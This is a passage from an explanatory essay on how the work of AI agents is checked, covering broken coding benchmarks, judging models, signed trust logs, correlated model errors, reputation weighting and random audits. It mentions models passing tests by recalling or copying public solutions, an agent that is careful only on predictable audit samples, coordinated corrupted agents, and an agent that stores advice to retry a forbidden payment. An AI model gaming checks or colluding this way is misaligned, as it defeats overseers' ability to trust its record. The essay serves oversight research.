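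The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and a model is more likely to fail a problem with flawed tests. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. An agent that wrote a correct solution to every problem as described could score as low as 84%.

A score above that level might be a warning sign. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning for one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for, and correctly identified the software release that introduced it. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. In such a case, the test program works as designed but is no longer independent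 of the agent.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

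Most of the flaws in the first audit lead to false rejections. The second audit also found tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. This was the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the human engineers.

Both figures give the share of *tasks* with such tests, not f, the share of wrong solutions that pass. They may also be too low, because the filter found suspicious tasks partly from traces of failed attempts, and an incomplete fix that passes leaves no such trace.

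Some models passed sound tests without solving the problems themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. The copied code may have been correct, but it is weak evidence that the models could solve a new problem.

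If no test covers a mistake, f is 1, no matter how many other tests the suite contains. Running the suite again doesn't help, though a clerk who looks again sometimes catches a mistake they missed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Reviewers who assume this can miss the same mistakes the tests miss.

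### Judging models

A model can also act as the validator, and on a narrow question it may do much better than a person. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. But Anthropic does not report how often the check blocked safe commands by mistake in this experiment. The check also tests for danger rather than correctness, so it might easily allow a wrong $80 refund.

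Other systems use a judging model to correct an agent's estimate of its own reliability. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) describes one in which an agent answers questions from medicine, finance and general knowledge and states its confidence in each answer. A small language model then scores the answers for correctness, informativeness and consistency. TrustBench learns how stated confidence relates to those scores, separately for each agent and field.

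It does this with isotonic regression, which fits the data as closely as possible without mapping higher confidence to a lower score. Suppose the judge's average score is 0.62 for answers the agent gave with 70% confidence, 0.74 for those with 80%, and 0.70 for those with 90%. The score drops between 80% and 90%, so the method merges those two groups. If they are the same size, 80% and 90% confidence both map to 0.72.

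When the agent later proposes an action, TrustBench uses this mapping to convert the agent's stated confidence. It gives the result a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7 to direct checks, such as whether a cited source exists and is up to date. Depending on the total, the action goes ahead, goes ahead with extra monitoring, or needs human confirmation. The lowest totals can block it.

The mapping reproduces the judge's mistakes. Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence in each of 100 decisions, and only 50 are right. A judge as lenient as the careless clerk, who confirmed 99% of correct decisions and 60% of wrong ones, would approve about 80 of them. TrustBench would then convert 90% to 0.80, when the right value is 0.50. This corrects some of the agent's overconfidence, but the new score is still 0.30 too high and now appears to be calibrated.

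Finding the error would require comparing the judge's scores with known answers, as Fiedler did with exam questions. Medical exam questions have answer keys, but Sharma and colleagues plot the agents' confidence against the judge's scores and don't report how often the judge was wrong.

The mapping also can't change how the agent's answers rank by confidence. If an agent is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, the converted numbers won't separate good answers from bad ones. In the paper's experiment, using the converted confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly. The full system cut them to between 10% and 13% of the starting number, so nearly all the benefit came from the direct checks. Those checks need rules suited to the field. When Sharma and colleagues applied one field's rules to another, harm rose by 25% to 35%.

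### Signed logs and the Progressive Trust draft

A digital signature is a code calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. A signature can therefore show who recorded an event and that nobody has altered the record, but not that the recorded verdict was right.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a scheme that derives an agent's trust scores entirely from signed records. It is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not a standard, and this version expires in March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

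In the design, an enforcement program stands between the agent and the systems it acts on. The program compares each proposed action with the operator's policy rules, permits or refuses it, and signs an entry in a log that the agent can't edit. It then calculates five scores from 0 to 1, each starting at 0.5:

| Score | What it compares | Default weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The agent's stated confidence with whether the rules permitted the action | 0.30 |
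| Judgment | The agent's requests for human help with how the person responded | 0.25 |
| Effectiveness | Sessions that reached their goal with other sessions | 0.20 |
| Precision | The agent's reversals of its own actions with all its actions | 0.15 |
| Adaptability | Refused actions with successful second attempts in the same session | 0.10 |

Scores drift back towards 0.5 when an agent is inactive. In one example, a judgment score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 days without new evidence, which halves its distance from 0.5.

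The program recommends promotion if all five scores exceed their thresholds, each has data from at least 20 sessions and none is declining, and the last 30 days contain no seriously negative event. A person must then approve the promotion with their own signature, and the operator can't switch that requirement off. Operators can make minor demotions automatic, but more urgent ones also need a person's approval, so a late answer could leave a failing agent with its permissions.

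The draft also lets an agent's permissions expand less visibly, because operators can write policy rules that refer to its scores. For example, a rule might permit certain network changes only if the agent's judgment score is at least 0.80. Such a rule can't exceed the limits a person has already set, but within those limits a rising score can unlock actions without anyone approving the expansion.

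Suppose the refund agent states 95% confidence and pays a refund that the customer wasn't entitled to. The program permits the payment because the shop's rules allow any payment under $100. The session ends with its goal achieved, and nobody reverses the payment. Every signature in the log is valid, yet the payment now counts as evidence of the agent's accurate self-assessment and effectiveness, and as an action it never had to reverse. Sato says self-assessment compares confidence with actual outcomes, but the "outcome" is whether the rules permitted the action.

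The precision score can even reward an agent for overlooking its mistakes. Its formula is

1 − min(1, reversal rate / 0.05).

An agent that notices its own errors and reverses 5 of every 100 actions scores 0, while an agent that makes the same errors and never notices scores 1. The draft recommends letting people exempt reversals with external causes, such as bad weather, but that exemption wouldn't cover reversals an agent makes to correct its own errors.

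The judgment score depends on how carefully people answer requests for help. By default, an approval within 30 seconds marks the request as trivial and counts slightly against the agent. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action individually spent about 8 seconds on each. If supervisors were that quick here, an agent would lose points even when it asked at the right moments. In the draft's worked example, the score rests on only three or four requests in 30 sessions, which the draft counts as enough data for a recommendation.

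None of the five scores uses a customer's later complaint unless the complaint leads the agent to reverse its decision. The log records everything the agent did under the program's supervision, but it does not record failures that surface weeks later.

### Recording how strong a check was

A shop could at least record what kind of check produced each verdict. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose this in *AgentReputation* for markets where AI agents offer to do software work. Each verdict comes with a "verification regime", which specifies the properties checked, the method and the conditions for success. The record also ranks the method by how informative it is and how hard it is to manipulate. Running tests ranks above automatic analysis that doesn't run the code, and below review by an expert who actively looks for weaknesses.

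In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, all verified by automatic tests. It has also done ten security audits, which only automatic scanners checked. A second agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits. Experts reviewed its audits, and its success rate on them was 85%. A customer who needs a difficult audit should prefer the second agent, even though the first has a longer record and a higher overall rate.

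The ranking alone doesn't determine how many automatic test passes should count as much as one expert's approval. The framework needs such numbers because it weights evidence by strength, and Chishti and colleagues list setting them as an open problem. They offer a design but no experiments. Even a sound ranking would reflect how reliable a method usually is, not how well a particular check was done. If an expert clicked "approve" without reading, the review would still be recorded as the strongest kind of evidence.

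Chishti and colleagues also point out that signatures don't stop whoever runs a log from deleting entries. Suppose the refund agent has 900 successes and 100 failures in individually signed records. If its owner deletes 54 of the failures, the posterior mean rises from 0.899 to 0.950, enough for promotion, and the signatures on the remaining records are still valid. They propose storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence on a blockchain, which no single participant controls. A missing record would then be detectable if its fingerprint had been stored, but any false verdicts on the blockchain would be permanent too.

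By the six properties, the four kinds of validator compare as follows:

| Property | Human approval | Test suite | Judging model | Signed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Clear if only that person can use the account | Clear if the shop runs the tests itself | Clear if the shop runs the model itself | Established while the signing key stays secret |
| Integrity | Depends on how the shop stores the approval | Depends on how the shop stores the result | Depends on how the shop stores the score | Alterations are detectable, but deletions may not be |
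| Independence | Weaker if the person sees the agent's decision first | Lost if the agent has seen the tests or the answers | Weaker if the agent's explanations sway the judge | The agent can't edit entries, but its own statements are among the inputs |
| Accuracy | People approved 40% of overreaching actions in one study and 86% of dangerous commands in another | About 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken | Unknown until someone compares the judge with true outcomes | No guarantee, since the log preserves false verdicts as well |
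| Coverage | What the prompt or output shows | What the tests check | What the model has access to | What the system records |
| Timeliness | Before the action, if someone is available | Usually before the code goes into use | Can be before the action | Immediate for actions, but later failures may never enter |

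## Checking validators against one another

Every kind of validator accepts some wrong work, so a natural precaution is to use several and compare their verdicts. How much this helps depends largely on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose the refund shop hires two more clerks as careless as the first. Each confirms 99% of correct decisions and 60% of wrong ones, and the shop records a success only if all three confirm. If their errors are independent, all three confirm a wrong decision 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%, of the time. The agent that is right 90% of the time then has about a 2% chance of promotion at its review, close to its chance with perfect feedback. If the clerks always make identical errors, all three confirm 60% of wrong decisions, and the agent's chance of promotion is 45%, the same as with one clerk.

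The voting rule matters too. If two confirmations out of three are enough, even independent clerks let through 65% of wrong decisions. This is more than a single clerk would let through, because each clerk misses more than half of the mistakes. The agent's chance of promotion rises to about 72%.

Real errors usually fall between independent and identical, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the agent's wrong decisions leave no trace in the file, so every clerk confirms them, and each clerk independently confirms 20% of the rest. Each clerk still confirms 60% of the wrong decisions overall, but all three confirm the same 50.4% of them, and adding clerks cannot bring that below 50%.

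### How far language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options each, 349 models had an average agreement rate of 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

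Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when their companies and architectures differed, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may reduce independence somewhat.

When one model's answers serve as the answer key for another's, errors the two models share are marked correct. If the judge also misses half of the questions the agent misses, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those, it confirms 30% of the agent's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves in this way, and underrated more accurate ones.

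A panel's overlap can be expressed as an effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine, so the effective number of independent judges is 9/4.13, or 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With the same correlation, even a panel of a thousand judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

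*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges comparing pairs of model responses provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and as 2.9 to 3.4 on two other datasets. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three models would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

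### Measuring a tester's independence from the builder

Standards for checking software have long required the tester and builder to belong to separate organisations. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that this no longer guarantees independent errors, since two companies may license the same model or train on the same public code. He proposes measuring the overlap for each pair of builder and tester.

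His starting point is a formula from research on software reliability in the 1980s. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on a given case, and t the chance that the tester would miss it. Both vary from case to case. The share of all cases in which a mistake gets past both is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive if the agent and the checker struggle with the same cases. Suppose again that 80% of refund requests are easy, and that the agent gets 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. A second model checks its work and would miss 20% of mistakes on easy requests and 70% on hard ones. On average, the agent errs on 10% of requests and the checker would miss 30% of mistakes, so if the two were independent, 3% of all requests would end in an undetected mistake. The actual figure is 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or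 6%.

Ghanem would measure this by planting known mistakes, chosen independently of the builder, and dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes by its miss rate on the planted ones. In the example, the ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. He recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

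A checker that misses 90% of all mistakes, whoever made them, also has a ratio of 1. If the planted mistakes are more obvious than real ones, the ratio will exceed 1 even without a shared blind spot. Calculating the ratio also requires first establishing the true outcomes of the agent's own decisions. Ghanem ran no experiment, and the idea that models which build, defend and test software all fail together remains a hypothesis.

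The closest evidence he cites comes from two 2026 preprints on programs written by AI. In one, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of the same program from five coding agents using 23 models, and found many shared failures where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five versions achieved less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Using different models helped in both studies, but the errors were still far from independent.

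### Inferring error rates from agreement

A shop might hope to learn which validators are unreliable just by comparing their verdicts. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, and people now also use it to combine the verdicts of judging models.

Suppose clerks A and B each confirm 95% of correct decisions and 20% of wrong ones, while clerk C confirms 95% of correct decisions and 90% of wrong ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions by the agent that is right 90% of the time, A and B will both reject about 66, of which 64 really are wrong. C will confirm about 60 of those 66. From this, the shop can infer that C misses about 90% of mistakes, even though it doesn't know the true outcomes.

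The full method uses every combination of verdicts:

1. Make a first guess at the true outcome of each decision, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating the guesses as true, estimate the agent's competence and, for each validator, the shares of correct and wrong decisions it confirms.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each decision was correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting a decision that is 70% likely to be correct as 0.7 of a correct one and 0.3 of a wrong one, until the estimates stop changing.

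Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of the separate verdicts. If A and C confirm a decision and B rejects it, the weight for "correct" is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.041, and the weight for "wrong" is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.014. The decision is therefore 74% likely to be correct. If A and B confirm it and C rejects it, the probability rises to 99%, although a majority vote would treat both cases the same.

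*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) explains that the same formula gives the best possible combination when someone knows the true outcomes and can count each validator's errors. Dawid and Skene's method estimates those errors instead. A second estimate, with "correct" and "wrong" swapped and every validator usually mistaken, fits equally well, so the user has to assume that the validators mostly do better than chance.

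Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is valid only if the validators' errors are independent once the true outcome is known. Suppose the shop uses two judging models that always give the same verdict, confirming 99% of correct decisions and 60% of wrong ones. It also has a clerk who independently confirms 99% of correct decisions and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 decisions, the models confirm 951 and reject 49. The two models always outvote the clerk, so the first guess always matches their verdict, and in step 2 they appear never to make a mistake.

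The clerk appears to reject 7% of correct decisions and confirm 26% of wrong ones, much worse than the clerk's true error rates. Step 3 then reproduces the first guess, so the calculation stops. The resulting estimate of the agent's competence is 0.951, no better than the shop would get from one careless clerk. The clerk who caught most of the mistakes now looks like the least reliable validator.

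Newer methods are designed to account for errors that judges share. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors that influence all the judges, such as the length or formality of an answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models dependence between pairs of judges, which it attributes to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts. *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations of agreement, that the verdict is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates them as new judgments arrive.

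These methods can detect some patterns of shared error, but only with assumptions about what those patterns look like. In the shop's case, two perfect models with a mediocre clerk would produce the same table of verdicts as two biased models with a careful clerk, so outside evidence is needed to tell which is true. If the shop has a few decisions with known outcomes, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) suggests using them to correct every judge's scores, which usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges.

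### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction is meant to get validators to make an effort and report honestly when nobody can check them. It rewards each validator according to how its verdict compares with the others'. For a model, the reward could be a training reward or more weight in later votes.

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a clerk whenever a second clerk gives the same verdict. Suppose two honest clerks independently confirm 99% of correct decisions and 20% of wrong ones. They will agree on 95% of the 90% agent's decisions. But if both approve everything without reading it, they will always agree and earn more.

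A better rule rewards only informative agreement. It takes the rate at which the clerks agree on the same decision and subtracts the rate at which their verdicts match on two different decisions. Two clerks who approve everything score 1 − 1 = 0. The honest clerks score 0.95 − 0.84 = 0.11, because they agree more often when they judge the same decision.

The main objection is that validators can still coordinate on a feature that takes little effort to check. Suppose 90% of refund requests are for less than $80, and both clerks approve exactly those. They always agree on the same request, and their verdicts on different requests match 82% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. They earn more than the honest clerks without checking whether any customer was entitled to a refund. Two models that both favour long explanations would agree on that basis without any deliberate coordination.

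Under other rules, each validator also predicts what the others will say. The "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that receives more support than the group predicted. If 20% of clerks reject a refund because they recognise a new type of fraud, and the clerks predicted on average that 10% would reject it, the method rejects the refund even though most clerks approved it. Bayesian Truth Serum uses a similar comparison to reward individual answers.

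These rules rely on each validator having informative beliefs about the others. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) doubts that language models with similar training meet this condition and weights their votes by reputation instead.

### Weighting raters by reputation

The Beta method that scores the agent can also score its raters. In Johnson's design for a knowledge base run by AI agents, a reviewer's vote counts as a success when it matches the final decision and a failure when it doesn't. The reviewer's posterior mean then affects how much its next vote counts.

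Weighting validators by how often they agree with the final decision works if the final decisions are mostly right. In the shop with two biased models and a careful clerk, the clerk agrees with the majority on about 924 of 1,000 decisions and gets a weight of 0.92, while each model gets almost 1. The clerk's weight is lower partly because the clerk is sometimes right when both models are wrong.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, also takes into account who gave each rating. Every participant divides its trust among the others according to its good experiences with them. The system then calculates each participant's global trust by adding up the trust it receives, giving more weight to ratings from participants who are themselves trusted. It repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. At every step it also reserves a small share ε of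 the total trust for participants chosen in advance:

new trust in j = (1 − ε) × Σ (trust in i × share of i's trust given to j) + ε × (j's reserved share).

Suppose the two models trust only each other and the clerk trusts both equally. With ε = 0.15 and the reserve divided equally among the three, each model gets 47.5% of the trust and the clerk gets 5%. If the shop gives the whole reserve to the clerk, the clerk's share rises to 15%. The reserve stops a group whose members trust only one another from taking all the trust, but somebody has to decide who should receive the reserve.

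Johnson combined the two scores and tested the design in a simulation of 100 agents with seven types of behaviour. Precision, the share of accepted entries that were good, was 0.826 under moderately difficult conditions and 0.807 under severe ones, compared with 0.791 and 0.740 for a majority vote. Requiring reviewers to commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's helped most, contributing more than 8 percentage points. Reputation weighting contributed 3.2 points under moderate conditions and 6.9 under severe ones. How a system collects votes may therefore matter more than how it weights them, at least for simulated reviewers.

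#### MiniRep

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation weighting on answers from real language models. Ten agents, three of them controlled by an attacker, answered each question, and an aggregation rule combined their answers. The test used 100 tasks each from competition mathematics, Python programming and labelling the emotions in short texts.

The researchers used seven attacks. In three, the corrupted agents coordinated on a wrong answer: one chosen at random, one chosen for its likely effect, or one that they supported with different-looking responses. In two more, they answered honestly for 30 tasks to build a reputation, and then either all of them attacked or only some did. In the last two, they made a small change to an honest answer, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. The researchers combined these attacks with four mixes of models and four choices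 of which agents to corrupt, for a total of 112 attack conditions for each kind of task.

MiniRep checks the current answer as well as the agent's history. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and a second program looks for signs of manipulation. Agents that run on the same model also share a cap, so three equally weighted copies together count for 1.11 times as much as one. The seven baselines were a plain majority vote, a vote among seven random agents, a running average of past quality, Beta reputation, EigenTrust, the TrueSkill rating system from online games, and Babylon, a composite reputation score.

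| Task and measure | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming, tests passed | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

MiniRep's gain in mathematics is substantial, and it beat all seven baselines in 84 of the 112 conditions. But it was already ahead without an attack, and attacks lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points on average, compared with only 0.9 for Beta reputation. Its advantage in mathematics therefore came from choosing better answers rather than from resisting attacks better.

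Beta reputation may have held up because its weights differ so little. Even with perfect scores of 1, three corrupted agents could outvote seven unanimous honest agents only if the honest agents' scores averaged less than 0.43.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of reputation. MiniRep consulted the small model's judgment before choosing an answer, while the baselines received it only afterwards, as feedback. That feedback was the same for every rater, so EigenTrust had no separate ratings to use. Zhang and colleagues present the scores as descriptive and don't claim statistical significance.

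The cap on copies requires the system to know which model each agent uses, and even then it may miss different models that make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. MiniRep would count these two models as separate sources.

### The Self-Confirmation Trap

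Some agents keep written lessons from past tasks and consult them later. If such an agent judges its own work, it can store a mistake as advice. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call this the Self-Confirmation Trap. In their example, a customer-service agent tries to pay for a changed reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

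A false lesson can make the agent itself less competent, unlike a false verdict in a reviewer's record. The researchers chose cases in which an agent retrieved a lesson that people had identified as a trap, and ran 60 attempts under each of three conditions. The agent repeated the mistake in 50% of attempts with the original lesson, 30% without it, and 20% with a corrected version. It completed 40%, 55%, and 65% of the tasks, respectively.

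One remedy, Execute-Distill-Verify, separates doing the work from drawing lessons from it. Two agents built on different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares all four attempts and proposes lessons. The first two agents then review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve.

On a set of retail tasks, annotators who didn't know which method had produced each lesson classified 5% of the stored lessons as traps. They classified 22% as traps when one agent reflected on its own work, and 11% for the strongest alternative, in which one model compared four of its own attempts.

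The researchers also applied different approval rules to one pool of proposed lessons, 80% of which were correct:

| Who has to approve | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 100% |
| Reviewer A | 90% | 40% |
| Reviewer B | 88% | 32% |
| Both | 82% | 12% |

If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would approve 0.40 × 0.32, or 13%, of the wrong lessons. The actual figure is close, at 12%, so two different models can make nearly independent errors on some tasks. But this evidence is weak, since the paper doesn't report the size of the pool and its percentages are consistent with as few as 125 lessons. Any wrong lesson that the human annotators also missed would be counted as correct.

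Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson discards 18% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, reviewer A alone would keep 720 correct lessons and 80 wrong ones, while both together would keep 656 and 24. The second reviewer therefore removes 56 wrong lessons but also 64 correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong lesson does more harm than a missing one. Each additional reviewer would discard more correct lessons and have fewer wrong ones left to catch.

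The cleaner memory also improved performance. On simulated customer-service tasks that the agents had seen while building the memory, an agent using it completed 86.6%, compared with 82.3% for the strongest alternative and 76.4% with no memory. On new tasks of the same kinds, the figures were 85.1%, 81.1% and 76.4%.

Review accounts for only part of the improvement. On the retail tasks, removing review lowered the success rate from 88.6% to 87.1%, and using one model for every role lowered the rate to between 86.6% and 87.1%. Adding two reviewers to the strongest alternative raised its rate only from 86.0% to 86.4%. The full procedure processed 85% more text to build the memory than having a single agent reflect on its own work.

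The reviewers in this design aren't fully independent of the work, because they carried out the attempts they later judge and may still hold the misconceptions they had then. They also vote on the existing evidence without trying out the lesson. If both misread a refund policy in the same way, they can unanimously approve a wrong lesson.

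## Auditing a sample against the truth

Two clerks who confirm the same 60% of wrong refunds always agree with each other, as do two perfect clerks. To tell the two pairs apart, somebody has to find out what really happened in at least a few cases. An audit is a costly check that reveals the true outcome of a selected decision. For a refund, the auditor might look for the returned goods in the warehouse and compare the case with the shop's policy.

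A few audits can settle a question that thousands of verdicts leave open. In the shop whose two biased models always agreed and made its careful clerk look unreliable, the models confirm and the clerk rejects about 63 of every 1,000 decisions. The models are wrong about 54 of those 63. An auditor who checks two of them at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one error, which would disprove the assumption that the models never make mistakes.

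Starting with disagreements takes little work, but the models and the clerk also agree that about 6 wrong decisions are right. The shop will find those only by auditing cases on which everyone agrees.

### What 50 audits can reveal

With the single careless clerk, 951 of every 1,000 decisions are confirmed refunds and 60 of those are wrong, or 6.3%. If the shop audits 50 confirmed refunds at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

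1 − 0.937^50 = 0.96.

One error doesn't show that the agent is unfit. If the agent were right 97% of the time, 1.8% of its confirmed refunds would be wrong, and 50 audits would find at least one error about 60% of the time. Fitness depends on the error rate, which 50 audits measure poorly. For the agent being audited, they find three errors on average, a rate of 6% with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. With 500 audits, the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

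The shop could also ignore the clerk and audit decisions at random, whether confirmed or not. Suppose it promotes the agent only after 59 audits without an error. An agent that is wrong at least 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing this test, and the 90% agent has a 0.2% chance. But an agent that is right 97% of the time has only a 17% chance. To treat good agents more fairly, the shop would have to allow a few errors and audit more decisions.

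### Measuring the clerk

Audits can also measure s and f, the shares of correct and wrong decisions that the clerk confirms, but only if the shop also audits decisions the clerk rejects. If it audited only confirmed refunds, every mistake it found would be one the clerk had confirmed, so f would appear to be 1.

Suppose the shop audits 100 of the confirmed decisions and 25 of the rejected ones. On average, it gets these results:

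| Clerk's verdict | Decisions | Audited | Found wrong | Decisions per audit | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 951 | 100 | 6.3 | 9.51 | 60 |
| Rejected | 49 | 25 | 20.4 | 1.96 | 40 |

The clerk therefore confirmed 60 of about 100 wrong decisions, which gives the right f of 0.60. If the shop had simply pooled the audits, it would have found 6.3 of 26.7 wrong decisions confirmed and estimated f as 0.24.

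As Lee and colleagues do with human labels for a judging model, the shop could now use s and f to correct the clerk's whole record. But the same audits already show that about 900 of the 1,000 decisions were right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when measuring a judge takes fewer true outcomes than auditing the work directly. Even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, it does so only if this ratio is above 1:

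p(1 − p)(s − f)² / [p√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − p)√(f(1 − f))]².

For the clerk, the ratio is 0.71. Correcting the clerk's verdicts would take about 1.4 times as many audits as ignoring them.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Using a model as judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second set of questions that included images. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, yet correcting them would have taken four times as many labels as direct auditing. In the best pairing, where GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, direct auditing would have taken 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure f.

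The clerk's verdicts are still useful for organising the audits. If the shop samples confirmed and rejected decisions separately, in proportion to their numbers, it needs about 29% fewer audits than plain random sampling would require. This works however careless the clerk is, because the estimate of the agent's competence comes entirely from the audits.

An agent's stated confidence can serve the same purpose, even if it is badly exaggerated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers, sampling each group in proportion to its size. The estimates typically missed the true accuracy of 80.5% by 2.5 points, slightly better than the miss of about 2.8 points expected from plain random sampling.

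### Drawing the sample

Suppose the shop audits 100 of 1,000 decisions and finds that 90 were right. If the sample was random, the agent's success rate is probably between 0.83 and 0.94. If nobody knows how the shop picked the cases, a bound that Choi and colleagues derive shows only that between 90 and 990 of the 1,000 decisions were right.

Choosing cases that look suspicious makes the agent seem worse than it is, and choosing cases that are easy to check will probably make it seem better. A shop should still investigate complaints, but it shouldn't count those investigations as part of the random sample.

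The draw also has to be unpredictable. If the shop audits every twentieth decision, an agent that takes care only on those decisions will have an excellent audit record. A clerk who knows which files an auditor will reopen can likewise take care only on those files. The safest time to draw the sample is after the agent has acted and the clerk has given a verdict, when neither can change the action or the verdict.

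It also helps if the auditor doesn't know the clerk's verdict. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student compares two sets of instructions for a language model, one of which asks for plain writing. The judging model finds no difference, but it favours long answers, and plain writing is shorter. To correct for this, the student scores 15 randomly chosen answers from each version without knowing which version produced them. The correction works even if the judge is biased, but it requires random sampling and good human labels.

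#### Auditing costly actions more often

A plain random sample contains few rare actions, which may be the ones that matter most. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 refunds are large, and the agent gets 16 of the large ones and 84 of the 960 small ones wrong. If the shop audits 88 refunds at random, only three or four will be large.

It could instead audit every large refund and a random twentieth of the small ones, which also comes to 88 audits. On average it will find 16 errors among the large refunds and 4.2 among the small ones, an unweighted error rate of 23%. Inverse probability weighting counts each audited small refund 20 times, which gives 16 + 4.2 × 20 = 100 errors in 1,000 refunds, the correct rate of 10%.

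The drawback is that the standard error of the overall estimate rises from about 3.1 points to 3.8, because the shop audits fewer small refunds, which make up most of the total. Choi and colleagues found a larger loss of precision when they divided 200 audits equally among confidence groups of very different sizes. The typical error rose from 2.5 points to 4.6.

The weights remove the bias only if the shop sets each audit rate using facts it has before the audit, such as the amount, and records the rate. Every class of action also needs a rate above zero. Once a promoted agent works without review, these audits may be the only feedback on what it does.

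### How many verified rewards a learner needs

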